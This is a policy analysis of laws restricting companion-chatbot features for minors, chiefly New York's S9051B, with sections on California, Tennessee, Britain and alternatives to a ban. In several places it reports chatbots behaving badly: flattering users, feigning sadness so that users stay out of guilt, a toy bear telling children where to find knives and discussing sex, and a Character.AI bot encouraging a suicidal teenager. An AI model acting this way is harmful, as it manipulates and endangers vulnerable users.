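| Relationships and opinions | Imply a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user; offer personal opinions or emotional appeals | "As your friend, I think you should quit the team." |
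| Flattery | Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "You're the cleverest person I talk to." |
| Questions about emotions | Bring up the user's emotions, beyond responding directly to a prompt | "You seem sad today. Is it your mum?" |
| Memory | Use health or personal information from more than 12 hours ago or from any earlier session | "Did your brother ever apologise?" |
| Harmful content | Promote or assist suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; produce sexual material; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Don't tell your parents about our chats." |

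Another feature is output that increases engagement at the expense of the chatbot's own safety guardrails. Finally, the attorney general's office may add other design features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

This power gives New York some way to deal with substitutes for the listed behaviours. The list clearly covers emotional appeals such as "please don't leave, I need you", but it doesn't clearly cover the "one more thing" teaser from the American experiment on farewells. The attorney general could try to add the teaser, but she would have to explain how it simulates companionship or deceives anyone.

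### Which chatbots the law covers

Despite the word "companion", the law covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It applies whether or not a company advertises its product as a friend, so ChatGPT and similar assistants almost certainly count. It therefore covers a study assistant that gradually becomes a confidant, a case that China's rules may not cover.

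The cost of such a broad definition is that the exemptions have to do more work, and there are only three:

- customer service chatbots, if they cannot respond on other topics
- tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, with the same condition
- systems that a business uses internally or to make its employees more productive

The condition is strict. Developers can instruct a language model to discuss only refunds, but users can often get it to discuss something else. If a teenager gets a shop's chatbot to write a poem, the shop might lose its exemption, but it would break the law only if it also offered a forbidden feature.

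New York's ban has no exemption for education, therapy or fiction, whereas the European Union's ban on emotion recognition allows medical and safety uses. Even a chatbot designed by a therapist may not ask a 16-year-old "How are you feeling today?" unless the teenager raises the subject first. A history app in which Abraham Lincoln answers questions also seems illegal to offer to minors, because it suggests that the chatbot is a human character. Few people would object to the app, and the attorney general is unlikely to sue over it, but the app's lawyers cannot rule out a lawsuit.

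### A homework chatbot and a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo uses a general homework chatbot. On Monday she mentions that her parents' arguments worry her. On Tuesday she uploads an essay, and the chatbot writes, "I'm glad you came back. Are things calmer at home? Your essay is brilliant."

"I'm glad you came back" suggests a human emotion and perhaps a personal relationship. The law has no exception for politeness, though the company could argue that the phrase is only polite, like a shop assistant's "happy to help".

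The question about home probably breaks two more rules, because it uses personal information from an earlier session and brings up her emotions unprompted. If she had begun by writing that her parents were arguing again, the chatbot could have responded to that, as long as it did not claim to feel sorry for her.

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the law doesn't define a session. If closing the app ends a session, the chatbot has to ignore her worry even if she returns ten minutes later. If a session lasts as long as she stays in the same chat window, the chatbot may use the information for 12 hours.

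Whether calling an essay "brilliant" is flattery may depend on the essay. Flattery normally means insincere or excessive praise, so accurate praise should be lawful, but the text leaves this for a court to decide. The company could avoid the problem by having the chatbot write, "The argument is clear, but the second paragraph needs evidence," which is also more useful to the student.

The restricted chatbot is therefore no worse at helping with the essay, but she may lose something because it doesn't ask her about home. She loses very little if an adult would have asked the same question that evening. If nobody else would have asked, the law may have removed something that helped her. The studies so far do not show how often that happens.

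### Proving that a user is an adult

The law sets two conditions for offering the features. The user must not be a "covered minor", and the company must have used a permitted age assurance method to establish this. A covered minor is someone the company actually knows to be under 18. The conditions have these effects:

- If the company has not checked a user's age, it must withhold the features, even if the user is 40.
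- If a user ticks a box saying that she is over 18, the company must still withhold them. If she says she is 15, it may take her word for it.
- If an adult passes a permitted check, the company may offer everything.
- If a 16-year-old gets through a permitted check and the company does not know, it has not broken this rule. It must withdraw the features once it finds out.

The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a memo in which New York's main business lobby opposed an earlier version of the ban, argued that a law that applies only when a company knows a user is a minor contradicts itself by requiring the company to check everyone. But the requirement to check prevents companies from avoiding the ban by never asking about age, and the knowledge standard protects a company that checked properly and was fooled.

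The attorney general may write detailed rules on age checks. Until she does, or until related rules for social media take effect, companies must offer users more than one way to prove their age. At least one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. For example, a separate firm could confirm that someone is an adult without revealing a name. After the check, the company must immediately delete the information it collected. It can presumably keep the result, since otherwise adults would have to prove their age at every login.

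The ban also burdens adults. Those who want a flirtatious companion have to submit to an age check, and those who refuse get the version meant for children. Companies may also find it cheaper to remove the features for everyone in the state. In China, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent similarly removed personas that adults could still lawfully use.

### Enforcement and penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can ask a court to stop or prevent a violation and to impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. She can also seek damages, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. All three versions of the bill set the penalty at $25,000, although a Common Sense Media fact sheet supporting the bill gave it as $5,000. The maximum penalty under the 2025 companion law is $15,000 a day, according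 to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

The text does not specify how to count violations. The message to the student in Buffalo contained at least three listed behaviours, which could mean one violation or three. If the chatbot sent similar messages to 1,000 students, the maximum penalty would be $25 million at one violation per message and $75 million at three. A judge could impose much less, but a start-up's investors would have to consider the larger figure.

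Compliance should be fairly easy to check. Companies must give the restricted version to every user whose age they haven't checked, so an investigator in New York can open an account, skip the age check and start talking. Any forbidden sentence in the replies is evidence of a violation, and the investigator does not have to pose as a child or prove what the company knew about its users. The attorney general must also run a website for complaints, which parents can support with screenshots.

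It is less clear whether a single forbidden sentence is enough to violate the law. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, raised this question. The law prohibits "design features" that generate certain outputs, so a company could argue that one stray sentence is an accident and not a feature. The attorney general could answer by citing the law's phrase "at any point". No developer can guarantee that a language model will never say it is happy to help, so if one sentence were enough, almost every chatbot company would be liable. Courts will probably look for a pattern, or at least a failure to take obvious precautions.

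### Changes between January and October

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill on 27 January 2026, after developing it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media. The first text, *S. 9051* (New York State Senate, 2026), differed considerably from both the second, *S. 9051--A* (New York State Senate, 2026), and the version Hochul signed.

| Subject | First bill | Second version | Signed law |
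|---|---|---|---|
| Calling itself "I" or "me" | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Flattery | Prohibited if the chatbot puts it above the user's safety | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Allowed, with punitive damages | Removed | Removed |
| Research and technical tools | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt if they cannot leave their topic |
| Age checks | At least one method that does not rely solely on government ID | The same | More than one method, and a user's word cannot prove adulthood |
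| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | The same | 1 January 2027 |

The Business Council observed that the proposed ban on pronouns would have stopped a shopping assistant from saying "I found three options for you." Saying "I" is also weak evidence that a chatbot is pretending to have feelings, so the sponsors lost little by dropping the ban.

The change to the flattery provision made the law stricter and less precise. The first bill covered only chatbots that put flattery above safety, such as one that praises a teenager's plan to stop eating. The signed law also treats a chatbot that overpraises a poem as unsafe.

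The first bill listed opinions, flattery and emotional questions as ways of simulating companionship. The later versions also made each a separate offence, so a company can no longer defend such a remark by arguing that it did not simulate a relationship.

Removing private lawsuits was probably the largest concession to business. The first bill would have let families seek punitive damages. If a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and the user then harmed themselves, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company showed otherwise. Because the list is so broad, it is sensible to leave enforcement to an official who can ignore trivial cases, but enforcement now depends on how interested each attorney general is. Families can still sue under other laws, as the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have done against OpenAI.

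The Senate passed the final version unanimously on 4 June, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*, and the Assembly did the same the next day. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, urged Hochul to sign it "as passed".

That request reflects an unusual practice in New York politics, in which a governor may sign a bill after agreeing with legislators to amend it later. Hochul had agreed to revisions to another AI law when she signed it in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The text on the Senate's website is therefore not always final.

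The law's start date is uncertain. The signed text gives 1 January 2027, as does *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Levy and Yanes, 2026). *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the governor's office said only that the rules would apply "in the coming months". *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027, and adds that Hochul attached an approval memo, where an agreement to change the date might appear.

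The ban takes effect on 1 January unless the legislature passes an amendment. That gives companies only nine weeks from the signing, whereas the original 180 days would have run until late April. No agreed amendment has been confirmed, so companies would be unwise to plan for June.

### Arguments over the list

Supporters mostly rely on cases in which teenagers died. At the signing, Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had discussed suicide with a chatbot but not with his parents (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). According to Brinsa's summary, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users neglect them, so that the users keep talking out of guilt.

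Deaths like these are strong evidence for banning chatbots from encouraging self-harm, but weaker evidence for banning them from flattering users or expressing opinions. Supporters can reply that a teenager is more likely to follow dangerous advice from a chatbot that seems to be a friend. This is plausible, but the British trial that linked warmth to attachment included only adults and found no harm to their emotional health on average.

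Common Sense Media's fact sheet gives the best argument for covering general-purpose chatbots. A student who asks a chatbot for homework help and then moves on to personal matters tends to treat its replies as advice from a trusted friend. A law limited to companion apps would not protect this student.

The Business Council made several objections that later changes answered, including those about pronouns and private lawsuits. Others still apply to the signed law:

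- A tutor that says "I think you did a great job" may break it.
- Schools and libraries use chatbots that have no exemption, and poorer students who cannot afford private tutors would lose most if companies withdrew them.
- A company that clearly discloses that its product is AI is still liable.
- Companies get no chance to correct a mistake before facing a penalty.
- The legislature should have waited to see whether the 2025 law worked.

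The objection about disclosure is the weakest, because users can become attached despite a notice, and a company could avoid most of the ban by displaying one. The argument for waiting is stronger, since the attorney general had not yet enforced the 2025 law when the Council wrote its memo in May. But that law mostly requires notices and safeguards, so a few more months under it would not have shown whether banning features works better.

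The education objection is partly right. A tutoring tool can explain algebra without expressing opinions or feelings, so companies could keep these tools if they changed how the tools talk. Some may withdraw them anyway if they cannot tell what is legal. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. New York could reduce this risk by exempting educational tools, as China's rules do.

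Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories were broad or undefined, and that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". One of the group's examples, which Brinsa repeats, is a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be flattery, a claim to feel emotion, or a kind response to a child who has shared something difficult.

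Another of its examples concerns memory. A child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The memory rule forbids the chatbot to use what it learned the day before, but the chatbot can still tell the child that the bar contains peanuts, as it could tell any user. A teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday is a harder case. The rule has no exception for safety, so on Tuesday the chatbot apparently cannot use that information even to be more careful. The sponsors wanted to stop companies from exploiting what children confide, and they could have written the rule to prohibit only that.

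The attorney general could clarify many of these points by publishing examples of lawful and unlawful replies. Engineers can currently test reliably for the phrase "I love you", but not for flattery.

### Whether the First Amendment allows it

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech, and much of S9051B restricts what chatbots may output. Tech:NYC has said that the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

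In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI companion. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The ruling helps New York a little, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and does not bind courts in New York.

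If chatbot output counts as speech, the law is harder to defend because it restricts sentences based on their content. Courts usually uphold such laws only if the state has a compelling reason and has restricted no more speech than necessary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed that the games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. Much of the evidence on heavy chatbot use is also correlational. Opponents could also cite the 2025 companion law as proof that New York had a milder option, and the argument for waiting would then carry more weight in court than it did in the legislature.

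New York has better arguments for banning some features than others. States may restrict misleading commercial speech, and a product that tells a child it is alive is arguably making a false claim about itself. The state's interest in preventing suicide is also very strong. Banning an opinion that a teenager asked for is much harder to justify. Under the law, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so the bans on encouraging self-harm could remain in force without the ban on flattery.

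Age checks raise a separate question because they also affect adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to let Texas require them on pornographic websites. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors, so it may also check who is an adult, and that the burden on adults was incidental. The ruling supports New York's age checks for sexual chatbots. It gives much less support to checks for chatbots that are merely friendly, because minors have the same right as adults to hear most friendly remarks.

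No lawsuit against S9051B appears to have been filed by early December 2026, but a related case may affect it. In November NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). That act restricts personalised social media feeds and overnight notifications for minors, and its rules are due to take effect on 25 January (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). S9051B's list of permitted age checks comes from that act.

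If NetChoice wins, the chatbot law would not automatically lose its age checks, because it contains its own requirements that apply when the other rules are not in force. But the court's reasoning could extend to those requirements too. NetChoice also sued on 13 November over warning labels on social media, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court had already blocked a similar law in Colorado. Given this litigation, a challenge to the chatbot law seems likely.

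### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, but it has been reluctant to do so without a national standard to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then turned to an executive order, which he issued in December 2025. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a proposal for national legislation that would override many of those laws but leave state child safety laws alone. New York's law is therefore in one of the safest categories politically. The exception applied only to the proposed legislation, though, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

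A federal chatbot law could be a greater threat to New York's ban. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that a House committee had approved the KIDS Act package, which includes a national standard for chatbots that minors use. The standard would require disclosure, breaks after three hours of continuous use, and mental health safeguards, which are all milder than New York's restrictions. New York could keep its ban if Congress made this standard a minimum, but not if Congress made it the only standard. Chatbots could then tell minors that they had missed them, provided they disclosed that they were machines.

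## Proposals for toys, romantic chatbots and adult users, and alternatives to a ban

New York's law restricts what chatbots may say to minors, but companies can still train affectionate models and offer them to adults. California has banned toys that contain companion chatbots until 2031. Tennessee's legislature considered making it a serious crime to train an emotional companion for users of any age, and Britain plans to keep under-18s away from sexual chatbots, but neither measure has become law.

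### California's pause on companion toys

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. The state Senate had passed it unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). The text gives no start date, so the temporary ban should begin on 1 January 2027, as new Californian laws usually do. In early December, Belsky (2026) still described it as upcoming in *When a toy becomes a friend*, so shops could apparently sell the toys for one more Christmas.

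The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features", and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A toy is any object "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. The law therefore applies a service category to the software and something close to a purpose test to the toy.

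Suppose a company sells a teddy bear that remembers a child's name and says it missed her. The ban clearly covers this bear. If the company relabeled it as a gift for adults but showed children playing with it in advertisements, the bear would still be covered because of the word "marketed". The company would have a better chance of avoiding the ban if it removed the bear's memory. A bear that doesn't remember the child from one day to the next arguably can't sustain a relationship with her, even if it tells her every day that it loves her.

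The age limit changed twice. The California State Senate's first draft (2025) covered toys for children aged 12 or under, and a later version covered everyone under 18. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that the wider version would also cover tutoring tools and learning platforms. The final text covers only physical products, which answers most of this objection, but a robot that teaches spelling through games is probably still illegal.

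Much of the evidence for the ban came from a consumer organisation, the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG). *SB 867* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, describes PIRG's 2025 tests of four AI toys. The worst toy was Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to strike a match, and discussed sexual practices at length. OpenAI does not let children under 13 use its models, yet companies market chatbot toys for children as young as three.

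Kumma's maker, FoloToy, stopped selling the bear after PIRG's report but put it back on sale within weeks. Mattel had earlier withdrawn Hello Barbie over privacy concerns. That doll, released in 2015, answered children with pre-scripted lines and stored details of their conversations. Bad publicity can therefore remove a toy from shops quickly, but it may not stop the toy from returning.

PIRG's tests are good evidence that some AI toys were unsafe, but they only partly support this ban. PIRG found dangerous and sexual content, which better filters might prevent, whereas the law prohibits companionship. It bans a toy bear that can become a child's friend even if the bear never mentions matches, and it might allow one that explains how to light them but doesn't remember past conversations.

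It is unclear how common these toys already are, because there are no good sales figures. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, said that they had "flooded" the market. But it also quoted Ted Lempert, whose charity Children Now backed the bill, saying that it would allow time to set standards before the toys "reach our children". AI toys are probably still much rarer than chatbots on phones, which makes the moratorium the closest to preemptive of the recent AI companion laws.

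Anyone can check compliance by buying a toy and talking to it. Enforcement is weaker, because the ban relies on lawsuits by people who have suffered an injury. They can seek a court order and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Parents whose child loves an illegal toy have little reason to sue. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew that a toy was illegal, but the final text contains no such protection.

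Padilla wanted a pause to give California time to write safety standards. But the law doesn't require anyone to write them, and it doesn't specify what evidence would justify ending or extending the ban, a weakness it shares with the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons. The California law also has no exemption for research, so a university in the state that built a few companion toys to study their effects on children might violate the ban on manufacturing them. The Reason Foundation argues that the pause merely postpones the safety question, which will be true unless someone does the research elsewhere or the legislature returns to the subject before 2031.

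### Tennessee's proposed felony

Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) took the opposite approach, targeting the people who train AI instead of those who sell it. As introduced, it would have made it a Class A felony to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things. In Tennessee, this class of crime carries 15 to 60 years in prison. Some of the eight were uncontroversial, such as encouraging suicide or murder, but others described ordinary features of chatbots:

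- providing emotional support, including through open-ended conversations
- developing an emotional relationship with someone or acting as a companion
- mirroring human interaction so that a person would feel able to form a friendship with the AI
- simulating a human being "in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms"

The bill would have protected adults as well as children. Anyone harmed by a violation could have sued for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages. A court could also have ordered the developer to shut the system down until it was retrained.

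One reasonable argument for covering adults is that lonely 40-year-olds can also become dependent on a chatbot. But many adults want a companion chatbot and understand what it is, so a government needs a stronger reason to take it away from them. This bill would have prevented a widower from using a companion he valued, and a psychologist from developing a chatbot to comfort patients between appointments. A ban on chatbots pleading with adults who try to leave would be easier to defend, because it would protect a choice they had already made.

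The bill was also poorly drafted. It excluded customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants from its definition of an "artificial intelligence chatbot". But the offences applied to training "artificial intelligence", a much broader term, so the exclusions seem to have had little effect. A company could have committed a felony by giving its telephone helpline a natural human voice. National Law Review complained that the bill would criminalise core features of virtually every major chatbot, which seems a fair reading.

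Even so, the bill might have missed many AI companions. A start-up can rent a general-purpose model and instruct it to act as a loving girlfriend, which may not count as training. The company that did train the model could say that it was teaching good conversation. Prosecutors would have needed training data and internal messages to prove otherwise, and both might be in another state.

The legislature replaced the whole proposal in April. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026) shows that the enacted version only requires a state commission to study AI and report by 31 January 2027. The House passed it 88 to 0, and the governor signed it on 22 May. According to the law firm Orrick, a separate, narrower Tennessee law aimed at systems that pose as professionals has restricted AI in mental health since 1 July.

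Tennessee thus got a study but no ban, and California got the reverse. Either state could have improved its law by including both.

### Britain's plan for sexual chatbots

On 15 June 2026 the British government announced age limits for what it called romantic companion chatbots. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement published that month by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposed a narrower rule than that name suggests, which would bar under-18s from chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Children could still use general-purpose chatbots, but anyone who wanted sexually explicit features would have to prove that they were an adult.

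A 15-year-old could therefore use a chatbot that plays a boyfriend and declares its love every night, provided that the service was not mainly sexual and the conversation did not become explicit. According to the law firm CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had also said that other apps would have to restrict "intimate functionalities". Nobody has defined this phrase, and its definition will determine whether such a chatbot is legal for a 15-year-old.

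In its fuller response in July, also called *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government added compulsory breaks for all users under 18. Experts will advise on their length and frequency. The government also claimed that Britain would be the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s, but China had already issued a rule against virtual partners for minors in April.

None of this is in force. The government plans to introduce the chatbot regulations, which will contain the definitions, by July 2027. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) describes a consultation that opened on 8 December 2026 and concerns only illegal content, such as child abuse images or encouragement of suicide.

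The best criticism comes from Andrew McStay, who directs the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University. In *Intimate Functionality* (2026), he argues that the government has mistaken AI confidants for romantic partners. He and Vian Bakir surveyed 1,009 British 13- to 18-year-olds who use AI companions. The teenagers mostly used ChatGPT (78 percent), mainly for advice. Only about 5 percent gave romance or sex as a reason.

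Just over half of the teenagers had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) adds that 44 percent would never choose an AI over a real person for a serious matter. Most were therefore not replacing their friends, and only 7 percent seemed to be withdrawing into relationships with AI.

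The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and general chatbots that people use for companionship. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, found children turning to chatbots for company. A rule for specialised sexual apps would affect few of these children.

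McStay is right about where most teenagers confide, but the most common use is not necessarily the most harmful. Five percent of British teenage users is still a lot of teenagers, and the survey may have missed others who were reluctant to mention sex. The government's consultation included reports of chatbots steering children into sexual conversations in ways that resembled grooming. A narrow rule against this is worth having, even if it wouldn't help the student who tells ChatGPT about her parents' divorce.

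Compulsory breaks are unlikely to help her much either. In the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, people became more attached to the warm versions after sessions of only five to ten minutes a day, which an hourly break would not have interrupted. Breaks may protect a teenager's sleep, but they don't change how the chatbot talks.

The government already has wording for a stricter rule. According to McStay, its product safety guidance for schools warns against AI that implies "emotions, consciousness or personhood" or tries to cultivate personal relationships. Ministers could start from this wording when defining "intimate functionality", though it would raise the same difficulties over ordinary politeness as New York's list.

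McStay would prefer regulators to adopt a standard published in June 2026 by IEEE, an engineering organisation. It makes 29 recommendations, including telling users that the AI only simulates empathy and looking for early signs of dependence. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator makes it binding, but engineers could start using it before politicians agree on a definition of intimacy.

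### The GUARD Act

The most direct proposal in the US Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors and require chatbot companies to check users' ages. The bill defines a companion partly by whether its makers designed it to simulate friendship or emotional interaction, so a company could argue its general assistant was designed for something else.

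Congress does not appear to have enacted the bill. The House and Senate also disagree about broader legislation. In August 2026 a Senate committee approved four bills on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the package the House had already passed "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### Disclosure and crisis rules

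California chose disclosure over restriction in October 2025. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not discuss sex or encourage self-harm. He feared the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, Newsday (2025) reported. The original version would have gone further by banning "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

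Newsom instead signed SB 243. In *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, Lima-Strong (2025) described this outcome as largely favouring the technology groups that had lobbied on both bills. The law, which also covers adults, requires companies to say that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps against sexual content and remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

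These rules cost companies little and do not restrict helpful conversations. The suicide procedure is the most valuable of them because it addresses the worst harm without requiring anyone to define emotional expression. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's suicide prevention office, which should show whether they are following their procedures.

The reminders are less promising, since 77 percent of the teenage users in McStay's survey already knew that AI cannot feel. Users spend an average of about two hours a day on Character.AI, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, so a typical user might never see a three-hour reminder. A company can also escape the special duties for minors by not finding out its users' ages, a loophole that New York closed.

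### Audits and approval before sale

In September 2026 California added requirements for risk assessments and independent audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed bills on both chatbots and audits. He also approved limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

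Auditors with access to a company's records could learn things that an investigator with an ordinary account could not, such as whether engineers earned bonuses for longer conversations, or whether teenagers' use rose after an update made the chatbot more affectionate. But without an agreed measure of dependence, auditors may only confirm that the company followed its own procedures. Auditors who depend on the company for future work also have a reason to be lenient.

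The Brookings Institution has proposed a stricter option, which is to require approval before a company can sell a companion at all. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) wants to replace "ship then see" with "prove then scale". This approach is attractive because it would make companies produce the evidence that regulators lack, whereas under a ban they have little reason to study a product they can't sell.

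Deciding what a company would have to prove is harder. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots is a good model for an approval study, but its results would not have settled whether to approve the warm version. The trial did not detect average harm, so a regulator concerned with that would probably approve it, while one concerned with the signs of dependence might refuse. Neither would know the effects on children, or on anyone after a year. The company would probably also have updated its model before the study ended.

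Britain already regulates some chatbots as medical devices if their makers claim that they diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. A company selling a chatbot as a loving friend does not need the evidence that may be required for one sold to relieve depression, although the same unhappy person might use either.

Approval would suit toys better than general-purpose chatbots. A toy company sells a fairly stable physical product, already has to meet safety standards, and could freeze the toy's software between tests. California could have used its four-year pause to build an approval system for toys. General-purpose chatbots change often and do many other things, so approval would be slow and would favour companies that can afford large trials.

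### Lawsuits and the end of Character.AI

Lawsuits don't require anyone to define a forbidden feature. A family has to show that a particular product caused a particular harm, which lets a court consider the whole conversation. The Florida lawsuit against Character.AI, for example, concerned the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. In their last exchange, he asked the company's chatbot whether he could "come home" to it, and it encouraged him to. A list of banned phrases might have missed this, because the words are harmless in most conversations.

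Legal and public pressure can also change a product faster than legislation. Character.AI announced in autumn 2025 that it would stop teenagers having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November, according to Health Tech World's *Teen boys using personalised AI for therapy, research finds*. California's governor had just vetoed broad restrictions, and New York's ban on companion features was a year away. The lawsuits were probably an important reason for the withdrawal, but politicians and the press had also criticised the company, so the effect of the lawsuits alone is hard to measure.

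The disadvantage is that somebody has to be hurt first. Families must then prove that the chatbot caused the harm, rather than an existing illness or trouble at home. Courts are also poorly suited to a small harm spread over millions of users, since few people will sue over an app that made them somewhat lonelier.

Compensation also depends on whether the company can pay. Character.AI, once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors. The service may continue, because a buyer won the platform at auction in December, subject to court approval. Lawsuits had helped change how Character.AI treated teenagers, but a new owner could treat them differently, and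 no court had made a rule for Character.AI's competitors.

### What young people would lose

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that bans would cut young people off from the benefits of chatbots. Some evidence from the British consultation supports this. A 15-year-old with dyslexia said that without a chatbot she would struggle and think less of herself. Charities described children who valued discussing their feelings without being judged.

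ITIF's argument is strong against laws that keep minors off chatbots altogether, as Newsom feared AB 1064 would, but weaker against a ban on a single feature. A chatbot can give the student with dyslexia the clear explanations she needs without telling her it missed her. Teenagers who want emotional support would lose more, because for them a warm manner may be part of the benefit. In the British consultation, 18 percent of respondents aged 16 to 21 indicated that young people see chatbots as a source of such support.

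Supporters of early rules reply that waiting for proof means letting the harm happen first. AIBM compares companions to social media, which spread among children before governments regulated it. Britain is now planning to take social media away from under-16s who have grown up with it, and the government admits that this will be hard for them. But the comparison doesn't show which AI features to ban. The University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children* (2026) argues that children's safety depends more on how companies design these systems than on who can reach them. That argument supports changing chatbots rather than barring children from them, so the 15-year-old could keep her tutor.
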